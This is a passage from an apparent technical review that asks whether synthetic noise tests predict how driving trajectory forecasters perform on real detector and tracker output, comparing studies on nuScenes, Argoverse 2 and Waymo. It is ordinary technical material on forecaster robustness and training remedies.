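Jost and colleagues added Gaussian noise at levels of 0.2 and 0.4 to the inputs of two nuScenes forecasters, QEANet and LAformer. minADE changed by only 0.75% to 2.06%. These figures average the size of the change in each scene, so improvements in some scenes don't cancel out losses in others.

They also removed neighbouring agents from Waymo scenes and tested two other forecasters, MTR and EDA. Removing the agents that human annotators had judged relevant changed minADE by 62% for MTR and 73% for EDA. Removing the agents judged irrelevant changed it by 13% and 17%. These results aren't directly comparable with those from the position-noise test, which used different forecasters and a different dataset, and a forecast should change when a relevant car disappears. Still, the large gap between the two tests suggests that position noise is a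 poor substitute for missed detections.

Jost and colleagues also tried compressing the information a forecaster uses about its neighbours. This cut LAformer's sensitivity to the stronger noise from 2.06% to 0.71%, but raised its error on curated tracks from 0.948 to 0.985 m, a larger increase than the noise caused in the original version. By these figures, the original LAformer was still more accurate under that noise, though less robust.

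Asamoah and colleagues tested a different output, whether a car on a motorway is about to change lanes. Their model's accuracy fell from 90.1% without noise to 86.5% at σ = 0.10 and 68.0% at σ = 0.50. The model became worse at recognizing lane changes than at recognizing lane keeping, probably because a lane change begins with a small sideways movement that noise can easily hide. The noise did not affect each car's lane or the list of cars present, so the model always received both correctly, whereas a real tracker can get either wrong.

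### Sensor noise and radio messages

The most detailed recent test is the larger of the two studies by Salehi and colleagues. They tested five published forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 (SIMPL, Forecast-MAE, QCNet, DeMo and DeMo++) by adding two kinds of noise to the tracks.

An object that the vehicle could detect with its own sensors received the distance-dependent noise described above. The probability of detection was zero if another object blocked the view. Otherwise it depended on the distance $d$ in metres:

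$$P(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & d \le 90 \\ (140-d)/50 & 90 < d < 140 \\ 0 & d \ge 140 \end{cases}$$

The positions of all other objects were assumed to come by radio from another vehicle or roadside equipment, which is called vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. Any error in a sender's estimate of its own location carries over to the positions it reports, so Gaussian noise was added to them, with a σ of up to 2 m, and up to 5 m in a later test. Every message arrived without delay, so no object went missing.

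The table gives the results for DeMo++, the least sensitive of the five, with six forecasts per agent. All rows except the first include sensor noise.

| σ of message noise | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no noise of either kind | 0.61 m | 1.12 m | 0.12 |
| 0 m (sensor noise only) | 0.86 m | 1.39 m | 0.16 |
| 0.5 m | 1.33 m | 1.88 m | 0.23 |
| 1.0 m | 1.82 m | 2.52 m | 0.28 |
| 2.0 m | 2.46 m | 3.40 m | 0.33 |

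At 2 m of message noise, DeMo++'s minADE quadrupled. Across the five models, errors grew by up to a factor of six. Forecast-MAE had the largest errors, followed by SIMPL with a minFDE of about 5 m, while QCNet and DeMo++ stayed below 4 m. The three models that rank highest on the ordinary Argoverse 2 leaderboard also did better under noise than the other two, so the noise test added little to the leaderboard ranking. However, Forecast-MAE did worse than SIMPL under noise despite ranking above it on the leaderboard.

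Sensor noise alone worsened DeMo++'s minADE by 41% and its minFDE by 24%. Salehi and colleagues describe all five models as fairly robust to this noise, which is true in comparison with the message noise. The sensor noise was 9 cm or less for anything within 90 m, so the result indicates robustness to errors of a few centimetres but doesn't show how the models handle errors of half a metre or missed cars.

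The sixfold increase mainly concerns radio messages. Without them, a vehicle would have no track for a hidden car, which is a different problem from having a track that is 2 m off. For targets that the vehicle's own sensors had seen for more than 90% of their history, minADE rose by about 52% with message noise of 2 m. Salehi and colleagues conclude that even a few noisy messages can do substantial harm. But sensor noise alone had raised minADE over all targets by 41%, so the messages may account for only a small part of the 52%.

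The assumed sensor range also affects the result. In *Mind the Noise*, Salehi and colleagues tested only DeMo++ and let the sensors reach up to 200 m. At that range, fewer objects depended on messages, which probably explains why minADE was slightly lower (2.37 m) with 2 m of message noise.

### Retraining compared with filtering

Salehi and colleagues then tried two remedies on DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE, respectively the least and most sensitive of the five forecasters. First, they retrained them on tracks with both kinds of noise, drawing the σ of the message noise at random between 0.1 and 2 m. Second, without retraining, they smoothed the target's track with a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines each new measurement with a prediction from a simple motion model, here constant velocity.

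| Error relative to no noise | Message noise of 2 m | Message noise of 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained, both models | at most about 1.2 times | at most about 1.5 times |
| Kalman filter, DeMo++ | about 2.5 times | about 3 times |
| Kalman filter, Forecast-MAE | about 4 times | about 8 times |

At 2 m, retraining closed more than 90% of the gap between DeMo++'s errors with and without noise. At 5 m, well beyond anything in its training data, the retrained Forecast-MAE had a minFDE of about 1.8 m, compared with 9.8 m for the filtered version.

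The comparison is less conclusive about filtering in general. The filter had fixed settings that correspond to measurement errors of 0.3 to 0.5 (in metres for position and metres per second for speed). With 2 or 5 m of noise, it gives each new measurement far too much weight and smooths too little. Salehi and colleagues chose the settings by trying several, but one fixed choice can't suit both 0.1 m and 5 m of noise. They also filtered only the target's track and left its neighbours' tracks noisy. A filter given the actual noise level for each object would make the comparison fairer.

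Independent noise is also the easiest kind to learn to remove. Argoverse 2 provides 50 past positions per object, and averaging 50 independent errors shrinks the error by a factor of about seven, from 2 m to 0.28 m. If the message noise was drawn afresh at each step, as the sensor noise was, a retrained network could recover most of the true track by learning to average. Averaging would not shrink an offset that lasted for the whole five seconds. The 5 m test doesn't address this, because it only makes the noise stronger.

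### A robot arm with a frozen policy

In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a complete robotic system, an arm that fetches drinks and throws away rubbish in cluttered scenes. A detector draws a box around the target in the camera image, and a policy, the network that controls the arm, moves the arm towards whatever is in the box. They kept the weights of both networks fixed and corrupted only the boxes passed between them, either dropping each box with some probability or shifting and resizing it by a fraction of its size. The score combines the task stages the robot completed with how quickly it finished.

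Their remedy, first-frame anchoring, gives the policy the first image of the episode, with its box, as an extra input throughout.

| Corruption | Score without anchoring | Score with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| none | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| 20% of boxes dropped | 71.2% | 89.6% |
| 60% of boxes dropped | 25.7% | 80.8% |
| boxes shifted and resized by 0.1 | 80.4% | 90.1% |
| boxes shifted and resized by 0.3 | 38.6% | 84.4% |

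Because the weights stayed the same, the corrupted boxes must account for nearly all of the drop within each column. The test also measures what the robot achieved, not just prediction error. But anchoring works only if the first box is right. A detector that picked the wrong drink in the first frame would direct the arm to that drink for the whole episode, and the tested corruptions don't include that error. Wu and colleagues had also randomly dropped or mislabelled boxes during training, so the policy had already trained with missing boxes.

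### Training and testing on the same noise

The largest gains in these studies also came from testing forecasters on the same kind of noise they were trained on. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues retrained a separate model for each fault and tested it on that fault. Salehi and colleagues used one noise formula for both retraining and testing. These results show that a forecaster can learn to handle a known kind of noise. The image networks in the previous section likewise became robust mainly to the corruptions they had trained on.

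In every case the researchers chose the noise themselves. Even Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, who started from faults on a real vehicle, replaced them with fixed, extreme versions. They warn that a retrained forecaster could become erratic again under a fault nobody simulated, and they left testing the retrained models in a vehicle to future work. Salehi and colleagues tested their retrained models only on Argoverse 2 tracks with added noise. Retraining closed over 90% of the gap for DeMo++ under that noise, but nobody has measured how much of the gap it would close on tracks from a real detector and tracker.

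## How do the errors of real detectors and trackers differ from added noise?

Most tests in the previous section added a new random error in every frame, independent of earlier errors, the errors of neighbouring cars and what the sensor could see. Real detectors and trackers make errors that last for many frames and depend on what the sensor can see. These errors often affect several objects at once or remove an object entirely. A forecaster that has learned to average out independent noise may therefore gain little on real tracks.

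### Errors that last

Part of the persistence comes from the tracker. Many trackers smooth positions with a Kalman filter, so each estimate still depends on earlier ones. In one dimension, and for an object that moves as predicted, the position error $e$ follows

$$e_{t+1} = (1-K)\,e_t + K\,m_{t+1}$$

where $m_{t+1}$ is the error of the new detection and $K$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the filter gives it. At $K = 0.3$, 70% of the hatchback's position error carries over into the next frame.

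The detector's errors also persist over time. Schröder, Marcinkus and Lienkamp (2026) point out in *Taming Perception Jitter* that successive detections of the same object are correlated. This is likely because a half-hidden car looks almost the same a tenth of a second later, so the detector tends to repeat its mistake.

To imitate such errors when training pedestrian forecasters, Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, use an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk that keeps drifting back towards its mean. In discrete form it is

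$$n_{t+1} = n_t - \theta\,(n_t - \mu)\,\Delta t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi_t$$

Here $n_t$ is the position error at step $t$, and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps. The long-run mean $\mu$ is zero for a tracker without a systematic offset, and $\theta$ sets how fast the error returns to it. The last term is a random push: $\xi_t$ is a new draw from a standard normal distribution at each step, and $\sigma$ scales it. With $\mu = 0$ the formula becomes

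$$n_{t+1} = (1-\theta\Delta t)\,n_t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi_t$$

which has the same form as the filter equation, with $\theta\Delta t$ in place of $K$. The correlation between one frame's error and the next is $\rho = 1 - \theta\Delta t$. At $\theta\Delta t = 1$ the noise is independent again.

The standard deviation of the error is $\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, not $\sigma$ itself. For a given $\sigma$, it is larger when errors last longer. Da Silva Martins and colleagues drew $\sigma$ for each pedestrian from the errors of a real tracker. They set $\theta$ to 0.15, which gives a correlation of 0.85 if one frame counts as one unit of time.

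Before the process was applied to trackers, *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models* used it to model how human drivers misjudge the gap to the car in front. That paper wrote $\theta$ as $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is roughly how long a misjudgement lasts.

### The same error size can do very different harm

Suppose the position error has a standard deviation $s$ of 0.3 m. With a correlation of $\rho$ between frames, the previous section's formula for the error in a speed computed from two successive positions becomes

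$$\frac{s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\Delta t}$$

If a forecaster then assumes constant velocity, the error in the forecast position grows in proportion to time. The table compares independent errors with errors that follow the process above, using $\theta = 0.2$ per second ($\tau = 5$ seconds). The last column leaves out the 0.3 m error in the starting position.

| Time between frames | Correlation $\rho$ | Velocity error | Forecast error after 6 s |
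|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0 | 0.85 m/s | 5.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.9 | 0.27 m/s | 1.6 m |
| 0.1 s | 0 | 4.2 m/s | 25 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.98 | 0.60 m/s | 3.6 m |

Independent errors do about three times as much harm as errors that persist across frames at two frames per second, and about seven times as much at ten. A noise test can therefore use the same standard deviation as real errors and still greatly exaggerate the drop in performance on real tracks.

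Something similar happens with real trackers. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) compared several Kalman-filter trackers on nuScenes, all running on the output of one lidar detector, CenterPoint. The paper's own tracker and an older one, Poly-MOT, had the same mean position error, 0.29 m, but the mean velocity error was 1.25 m/s for Poly-MOT and 0.26 m/s for the new tracker. Osterburg and colleagues attribute the difference to Poly-MOT's settings, which make the filter replace its old estimate with each new measurement instead of blending the two (in the terms used above, $K$ is close to 1).

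Errors that persist across frames are harder to average out. Averaging ten positions reduces a typical error of 0.3 m to 0.09 m if the errors are independent, but only to 0.26 m if consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging may have helped the retrained DeMo++, but it would do little against persistent errors.

### Distance, occlusion and line of sight

Added noise usually doesn't depend on the scene, or depends only on distance. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) used the Waymo data to score how consistent a detector's confidence, position, size and heading were from one frame to the next. This stability fell with distance, but it also rose with the number of lidar points on an object, up to about 125 points.

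More accurate detectors were usually more stable. Wang and colleagues report no evident correlation between accuracy and stability, but in their scores for 11 vehicle detectors, the two have a correlation of about 0.83. The one large exception was TransFusion, which combines lidar with cameras. It was the most accurate of the 11, but six others were more stable.

For lidar, distance seems to affect whether an object is detected more than how accurately it is located. Xu and colleagues grouped agents on nuScenes by their distance from the vehicle. Lidar trackers located distant agents much more precisely than camera trackers did, but were nearly as poor at detecting them. A noise formula that only increases position error with distance captures the less important effect and omits missed detections.

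Occlusion produces errors that change as the vehicle moves. On test drives, Schröder and colleagues passed a row of diagonally parked cars that partly hid one another. As they drove past, different parts of each car came into view and the detected boxes shifted. The tracker treated these shifts as motion. In two scenes, it assigned parked cars speeds between 0.6 and 7.8 m/s, and some of their forecast paths crossed the test vehicle's path.

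Camera-based detectors misplace objects mostly along the line of sight, because a single image shows an object's direction accurately but its distance poorly. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll et al., 2024) describes duplicate detections of one object at several depths along the same viewing ray, sometimes with different classes. A forecaster could then receive two cars, one behind the other, where there is only one. Gaussian noise that is equal in all directions would shift the car sideways as often as along the line of sight, and would never duplicate it.

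Overlapping cameras can also detect the same object twice. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) removes duplicates by merging detections of the same class whose centres are close together. It uses a smaller radius for pedestrians than for vehicles, because pedestrians can be closer together. Any such rule will sometimes merge two real objects or leave a duplicate.

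Even with lidar, the errors depend on the object's class and direction. Pedestrians reflect few laser pulses, so their positions are less certain, and often only one end of a bus is visible, which leaves its length and centre uncertain. When Osterburg and colleagues gave the filter separate noise settings for each class, aligned with each object's own axes, it made 190 identity switches, compared with 235 for Poly-MOT.

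### Errors that neighbours share

Parked cars in a row look alike from the vehicle and hide one another in similar ways, so a detector can misjudge all their headings in a similar way. In one example from Hanselmann and colleagues, a camera detector made similar heading errors for a whole group of cars in a parking area. Noise drawn separately for each car didn't reproduce this pattern.

When errors are independent, a forecaster that uses neighbouring agents can easily recognise one wrongly oriented car among nine correctly oriented ones. It loses this check when all ten have the same error, because their agreement makes the wrong orientation look correct.

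The evidence for shared errors is mostly visual, though. Hanselmann and colleagues also measured how closely several kinds of artificial error matched those of the camera detector DETR3D, where lower scores are better. For position, Gaussian noise with one fixed setting per class scored 0.479, a network that adjusted the noise to each object's state scored 0.116, and their model, which considers the whole scene, scored 0.053. For heading, the last two were nearly equal, at 0.059 and 0.060. Fixed Gaussian noise was therefore a poor imitation of the detector's errors, and most of the improvement came from adapting the noise to each object. Because the scores compare average errors, they can't be used to tell whether neighbouring objects share errors.

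### Missing and invented agents

In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) ran three perception systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2. On nuScenes, the systems found 60–70% of cars and 43–57% of trucks. In *Mind the Noise*, Salehi and colleagues assumed that a vehicle's sensors never miss an unobstructed object within 110 m. The nuScenes figures aren't directly comparable with this assumption because they include partly hidden cars. Kaul and colleagues also count a car as missed if its detected centre is more than 2 m off, so some of the missed cars were only misplaced.

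Misses can last many seconds. On Argoverse 2, one system had no match for a real vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds. In a nuScenes scene, the same system missed the car in front for 38 frames, or 19 seconds. It found 60% of cars overall. If each observation were instead deleted independently with 40% probability, the chance of losing a given run of 38 frames would be less than one in a quadrillion.

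A slightly better model makes the chance of a miss depend on whether the system missed the object in the previous frame. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used a two-state Markov chain to do this in driving simulations. If a missed car has a 90% chance of being missed again in the next frame, and a detected car has a 6.7% chance of being missed, the system detects 60% of cars on average and the average gap lasts ten frames. If misses were independent with the same overall rate, the average gap would be 1.7 frames. Two tests can therefore remove the same share of observations but give the forecaster very different histories.

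Some of the persistence comes from differences between cars rather than from memory. A car behind a hedge may be hard to detect in every frame, while one in the open is easy to detect in every frame. A Markov chain with the same settings for every car doesn't account for these differences.

False agents can last just as long. On nuScenes, one lidar system tracked a nonexistent vehicle 20 to 25 m ahead for 39 frames, or 19 seconds. The artificial false agents in the video-retrieval study from the previous section lasted at most five frames. A forecaster might learn to ignore such short tracks, but a 19-second track looks like that of a real car.

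The system that combined lidar and cameras produced 3,440 false car tracks on nuScenes, while the two lidar systems produced 36,239 and 40,172. Kaul and colleagues kept every detection with a confidence of at least 0.1. A higher threshold would remove many false tracks but also some real cars, and the same threshold isn't equally strict for all three detectors. No single rate of false agents would represent real perception in general.

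### Tracks that start late or break

A tracker starts a track only from a detection with high enough confidence. In the system of Osterburg and colleagues, for example, a detection that matches no existing track must exceed a confidence threshold to start a new one. A distant car may be in view for several seconds before its detections exceed the threshold, so the forecaster first receives it with little or no history.

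Trackers also end a track when the object goes undetected for too long. The tracker in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* keeps a lost track for at most two annotated frames, or one second on nuScenes. If a car is hidden behind a lorry for two seconds, it returns with a new identity and no history. Keeping lost tracks longer would help, but would increase the chance of attaching the car's history to a different car.

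Complete identity switches are rare by comparison. The trackers that Osterburg and colleagues list made 190 to 326 switches and roughly 84,000 correct matches on the nuScenes validation data, or about one switch for every 260 to 440 matches. The SHARP experiment in the previous section scrambled far more, 80% of the links between objects. However, real switches probably occur mostly where cars drive close together, which is also where a forecast matters most.

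### Wrong speeds and headings

Many forecasters receive speed and heading as separate inputs, and both can be wrong even when the position is nearly right. To filter out false speeds, *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* compares an object's position with the positions half a second before and after, and accepts a speed only if both movements are negligible or both are in the same direction. This removes many jumps caused by matching the wrong objects, but it needs the next frame, so on a moving car every speed would arrive half a second late.

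Heading errors are often complete reversals. A detector can confuse the front and rear of a parked car, which has no motion to indicate its heading. The same system therefore assumes that parked cars face the direction of traffic on their side of the road, which is usually but not always true.

An average heading error doesn't show whether a tracker makes many small errors or a few reversals. The trackers that Osterburg and colleagues tested had mean heading errors of 0.25 to 0.30 radians (14° to 17°). A mean of 14° could result if every car's estimated heading were off by 14°, or if 8% were exactly backwards and the rest were perfect. Gaussian noise with the same mean error would almost never reverse a heading. The fixed 90° error that Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues tested, described in the previous section, is larger than most real errors, but it is closer to a reversal than a small Gaussian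 error is.

### How large are the errors?

The table compares the sensor noise that Salehi and colleagues used (0.001 times the distance) with the mean errors that Osterburg and colleagues measured on nuScenes.

| Quantity | Added noise at 30 m (standard deviation) | Added noise at 100 m (standard deviation) | Real trackers (mean error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.03 m | 0.10 m | 0.29–0.33 m |
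| Velocity | 0.03 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.26–1.25 m/s |
| Heading | 1.7° | 5.7° | 14–17° |

Xu and colleagues found a wider range of position errors for seven other combinations of detector and tracker on nuScenes, from 0.24 m for the best lidar system to 0.64 m for the worst camera system.

To compare the mean errors with the synthetic noise, we need to convert them to standard deviations. If the position errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of $s$ along each of two axes, the mean error is $s\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about $1.25\,s$. Mean errors of 0.24 and 0.64 m therefore correspond to standard deviations of about 0.2 and 0.5 m. The synthetic formula reaches 0.2 m only at a distance of 200 m.

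Real errors aren't Gaussian, so this conversion is rough. Nine cars with errors of 0.1 m and one with an error of 1.5 m also have a mean error of 0.24 m, and the tenth car's error would probably cause most of the harm to the forecasts. The mean also covers only matched objects. Xu and colleagues allow matches up to 2 m, so larger errors count as misses and don't raise the mean.

The datasets differ too. Salehi and colleagues added their noise to Argoverse 2 tracks, which already contain some tracker error, while the measured errors are from nuScenes, which has different sensors, streets and annotations. The trackers that Osterburg and colleagues tested are recent, but the CenterPoint detector dates from 2021, and newer detectors may be more accurate. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain a roughly tenfold gap in heading error at 30 m.

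Earlier studies that added position noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 m came much closer to the size of real errors, but they drew the noise independently for each frame. At ten frames a second, even independent errors of 0.2 m produce a velocity error of 2.8 m/s, more than twice the worst mean in the table.

A developer also can't simply base the size of the noise on the tracker's own estimate of its uncertainty, because that estimate can be far too small. Osterburg and colleagues checked how often the true error exceeded a limit that it should exceed only 5% of the time. It did so in 25% of cases with their best-calibrated settings and in 94% with the settings that gave their most accurate tracking.

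### When a benchmark hides the problem

All the measured errors so far come from public datasets or a few scenes. Schröder and colleagues found that a benchmark's errors can differ from those of a particular car, even when both come from real detectors.

They wanted to stop their research vehicle from braking for parked cars that seemed to move. Autoware, the open-source driving software it runs, treats an object as moving if its estimated speed exceeds a threshold. As an alternative, they trained the detector to estimate the uncertainty of each position as well. They then took up to ten recent detections of an object, split them into an earlier and a later half, and computed

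$$z = \frac{|\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2/n_1 + \sigma_2^2/n_2}}$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the mean positions in the two halves, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the average variances that the detector estimated, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of observations. Because successive detections are correlated, they counted each half as a single observation. An object counts as moving only if $z$ exceeds a threshold, initially 1.96. Otherwise the software sets its speed to zero.

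Suppose the mean positions of the two halves are 0.5 m and 0.5 s apart, which suggests a speed of 1 m/s. If the detector estimates a standard deviation of 0.1 m, $z$ is 3.5 and the object is moving. If it estimates 0.3 m, $z$ is 1.2 and the shift could easily be jitter. A speed threshold would treat both cases the same way.

On nuScenes, the new method did no better than the speed threshold. Its average precision in separating moving from stationary vehicles was 0.94, against 0.95 for the threshold, and both scored 0.98 for pedestrians. On the road, Schröder and colleagues report far fewer false movements and unnecessary stops with the new method. By their account, nuScenes vehicles fall into two clear groups, one nearly stationary with a low $z$ and one at ordinary urban speeds with a high $z$, so either method separates them. Their own recordings contained a third group, which they call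 the jitter band, with noticeable speeds but low to moderate $z$. A speed threshold wrongly classifies most of this group as moving.

The road result is weaker evidence than the benchmark result. Schröder and colleagues had no ground truth for the drives and give no counts of false movements or stops. They saw no moving cars that the method wrongly treated as stationary, but without labels they could have overlooked some. Besides driving in a different location, the vehicle used a different tracker and a lighter detector, which had a range of 100 m, about twice the usual nuScenes range, and was fine-tuned on only about 16 minutes of driving. Any of these differences could have created the jitter band.

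Whatever the exact cause, real tracks from different detectors are different test conditions. The nuScenes detector was trained on plenty of data from the sensors it was tested on, while the detector on the research vehicle had very little such data. A forecaster that copes well with the first detector's errors could still, when run on the second detector's tracks, predict that a parked car is about to pull out.

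## Does synthetic noise predict or repair the losses of driving forecasters on real tracks?

Synthetic noise only partly predicts and repairs the losses of driving forecasters on real tracks. In the most direct comparison for driving, tests with artificial errors correctly showed that identity switches were the least harmful kind of tracking error, but they left out the largest source of loss, vehicles that the detector never found. Training a forecaster on artificially shifted positions helped slightly on tracks from camera systems and hurt slightly on tracks from a lidar system. Training on real tracker output helped more, but the gain varied greatly between studies.

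### Replacing the annotations with real tracks

For this comparison, Xu and colleagues ran two forecasters trained on curated nuScenes tracks, AgentFormer and LaPred, on the output of seven detection and tracking systems without retraining them. AgentFormer processes the past positions of all agents together in one attention network and receives the map as an image. LaPred is a simpler network that receives nearby lanes as lines. Both forecast the next six seconds from two seconds of history.

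The table gives the results, with minFDE in metres. The share of missed objects is worked out from the error counts in the paper.

| Input tracks | Objects missed | Mean position error | AgentFormer mAPf | AgentFormer minFDE | LaPred mAPf | LaPred minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 0% | 0 m | 0.343 | 3.98 | 0.757 | 2.32 |
| True positions, identities from a tracker | 0% | 0 m | 0.317 | 4.02 | 0.730 | 2.51 |
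| CenterPoint (lidar) | 49% | 0.24 m | 0.112 | 4.35 | 0.285 | 2.82 |
| VoxelNext (lidar) | 51% | 0.26 m | 0.096 | 4.41 | 0.317 | 2.91 |
| MegVii + AB3DMOT (lidar) | 60% | 0.32 m | 0.089 | 4.41 | 0.227 | 3.56 |
| UniAD (camera) | 69% | 0.47 m | 0.069 | 4.61 | 0.180 | 3.42 |
| MUTR3D, larger network (camera) | 65% | 0.55 m | 0.055 | 6.29 | 0.198 | 3.04 |
| MUTR3D, smaller network (camera) | 65% | 0.61 m | 0.042 | 7.15 | 0.152 | 3.55 |
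| ViP3D (camera) | 67% | 0.64 m | 0.056 | 4.40 | 0.142 | 3.17 |

Even with the most favourable real tracks, AgentFormer lost two-thirds of its forecasting average precision and LaPred lost more than half. These scores can be compared only within the table, because the baselines differ elsewhere in the paper. For example, AgentFormer scores 0.388 on curated tracks in another test, and LaPred scores 0.588 when it makes five forecasts per agent.

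LaPred had the higher average precision on every set of tracks, but it was already far ahead on curated ones. The table covers only two forecasters, too few to tell whether a synthetic test would rank models correctly.

### Most of the loss comes from missing vehicles

The distance scores changed much less than average precision. With CenterPoint tracks, AgentFormer's minFDE rose by only 9%. With ViP3D tracks, AgentFormer's miss rate fell slightly, from 0.359 to 0.353, although ViP3D had missed two-thirds of the objects. These scores leave out undetected agents, which are often distant. Xu and colleagues found that forecasts for distant agents are worse even with curated tracks, so when a tracker misses them, the remaining agents are easier to forecast.

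An earlier version of the study, *Challenges of Using Real-World Sensory Inputs for Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Chambon and colleagues, 2023), breaks AgentFormer's results down by class, which allows a rough estimate of how much the missing vehicles cost. By its counts, CenterPoint found 57% of the cars, 60% of the buses and 11% of the trucks. Suppose that AgentFormer had forecast the detected vehicles as well as it did with curated tracks, and that CenterPoint had invented none. Multiplying each class's curated score by the share found, and averaging, gives

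$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,(0.375 \times 0.57 + 0.354 \times 0.60 + 0.300 \times 0.11) \approx 0.15$$

The curated score was 0.343 and the real one 0.112, so missing vehicles would account for about four-fifths of the drop. No forecaster that works from tracks can recover that part. The estimate assumes that the vehicles CenterPoint missed were no harder to forecast than the rest, and that it missed the same share of vehicles at the moment of the forecast as in its tracks overall. Neither assumption will be exactly true, but the estimate is unlikely to change much.

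The truck figure looks odd because all seven systems, whether they used lidar or cameras, missed between 87% and 90% of the trucks, while the systems that Kaul and colleagues tested missed only about half. Such a uniform failure suggests that the evaluation contributed to it, perhaps through mismatched class labels. mAPf gives each class equal weight, so trucks make up a third of the score although they are only about 13% of the objects. The loss is still large for cars alone, where AgentFormer's score fell from 0.375 to 0.163 with CenterPoint tracks.

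### Position error doesn't determine forecast error

Among detected agents, the average position error was a poor guide to how much the forecasts worsened. ViP3D misplaced objects by 0.64 m on average and the smaller MUTR3D by 0.61 m, but AgentFormer's minFDE was 4.40 m with ViP3D and 7.15 m with MUTR3D. A synthetic test that matched only the average error would have predicted nearly the same loss for both.

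The earlier version suggested that ViP3D and UniAD tracks might suit forecasting better, even when they are less accurate, because both systems train detection and tracking together with a forecaster. But that version tested only AgentFormer. When Xu and colleagues added LaPred, LaPred's minFDE was slightly lower with the larger MUTR3D (3.04 m) than with ViP3D (3.17 m) or UniAD (3.42 m), so the problem with the MUTR3D tracks harmed AgentFormer in particular. MUTR3D's errors may change more from frame to frame, which would produce larger errors in apparent speed, but nobody measured this.

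Xu and colleagues conclude that lidar systems detect and track better but produce only marginally better forecasts. That fairly describes AgentFormer's distance scores when the comparison is with ViP3D and UniAD, but not LaPred's average precision, which was 0.227 to 0.317 with lidar tracks and 0.142 to 0.198 with camera tracks.

### Do injected errors rank the same way as real ones?

To find out which errors did the damage, Xu and colleagues injected four kinds into the curated tracks, in varying proportions:

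- They moved observations by up to 2 m.
- They deleted past observations.
- They added false detections within 5 m of an agent.
- They swapped identities between agents within 5 m of each other.

Moved positions lowered mAPf the most and swapped identities the least, for both forecasters.

A second test, using identity errors from a real tracker, supports what the synthetic test suggested, that such errors do little harm. It kept every true position but used CenterPoint's tracker to link the positions into tracks. The tracker made 165 identity errors, compared with between 2 and 79 in the seven real systems. Yet average precision fell only from 0.343 to 0.317 for AgentFormer and from 0.757 to 0.730 for LaPred. The errors had a larger effect on the accuracy of individual forecasts, with LaPred's minFDE rising by 0.20 m, or 9%.

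The evidence that position errors do the most harm is less direct. Forecasts were better with lidar tracks, which are more precise, but the lidar systems also missed fewer objects. No experiment isolated the effect by using tracks with a detector's position errors but no missing or invented agents. The synthetic ranking also depends on how large each perturbation was. A shift of 2 m is three to eight times the average position error of the seven systems, and there is no obvious way to compare the severity of moving 30% of the positions with that of swapping 30% of the identities.

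The injected deletions are also much milder than real misses. Xu and colleagues never deleted an agent's current position, because the forecaster would then have had nothing to forecast from and the result would have been obvious. This makes sense for studying forecasters, but it means the synthetic deletions only create gaps in the history of vehicles that are visible now, while most of the real loss came from vehicles with no track at all. A developer who applied the synthetic ranking to the whole system would work on position accuracy first and might neglect missed detections.

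### Training on shifted positions

Xu and colleagues then tested whether training could close the gap. They continued training LaPred, the stronger forecaster, for 30 epochs, using either curated tracks with 30% of the past positions randomly shifted or the real output of one of three tracking systems on the training drives. They tested each version on real tracks from the validation drives. The table shows how average precision and minFDE changed.

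| Test tracks | mAPf before | Change after shifted positions | Change after real tracks | minFDE before | Change after shifted positions | Change after real tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNext (lidar) | 0.317 | −0.007 | +0.022 | 2.91 m | +0.06 m | −0.28 m |
| UniAD (camera) | 0.180 | +0.007 | +0.018 | 3.42 m | −0.32 m | −0.78 m |
| MUTR3D, larger (camera) | 0.198 | +0.009 | +0.010 | 3.04 m | −0.19 m | −0.29 m |

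On the lidar tracks, training with shifted positions made all four scores very slightly worse, including minADE and the miss rate, which counts as negative transfer by the definition used here. On the camera tracks it helped a little. With MUTR3D, it raised average precision almost as much as training on MUTR3D's own tracks did, and improved minFDE about two-thirds as much.

The size of the shifts may explain the difference. If the shifts were uniform within 2 m along each axis, shifting 30% of the positions gives an average error of about 0.46 m over all positions. That is close to the errors of UniAD (0.47 m) and the larger MUTR3D (0.55 m), and almost twice that of VoxelNext (0.26 m). LaPred may therefore have learned to rely less on positions that the lidar had measured well. However, Xu and colleagues report that shifting 10% or 50% of the positions gave worse results than 30%. They don't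 say which tracks they used for this comparison, so a smaller perturbation may still have suited the lidar.

Three gaps limit what the experiment can show about transfer. It doesn't report how the retrained LaPred performed on shifted positions, so we don't know whether the training produced any synthetic robustness that could have carried over. It also doesn't include a model trained for another 30 epochs on clean tracks, so some of the gains might come from the extra training alone. Finally, it gives only one result per condition, and a change of 0.007 in average precision in either direction could easily be within the variation between training runs.

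### Why did even real tracks help so little?

Xu and colleagues were more struck by the average precision in the last column. Even after training on real tracks, LaPred reached only 0.339 with VoxelNext, compared with 0.760 with curated tracks. They conclude that basic adaptation methods cannot easily fix the problem, and they give three reasons.

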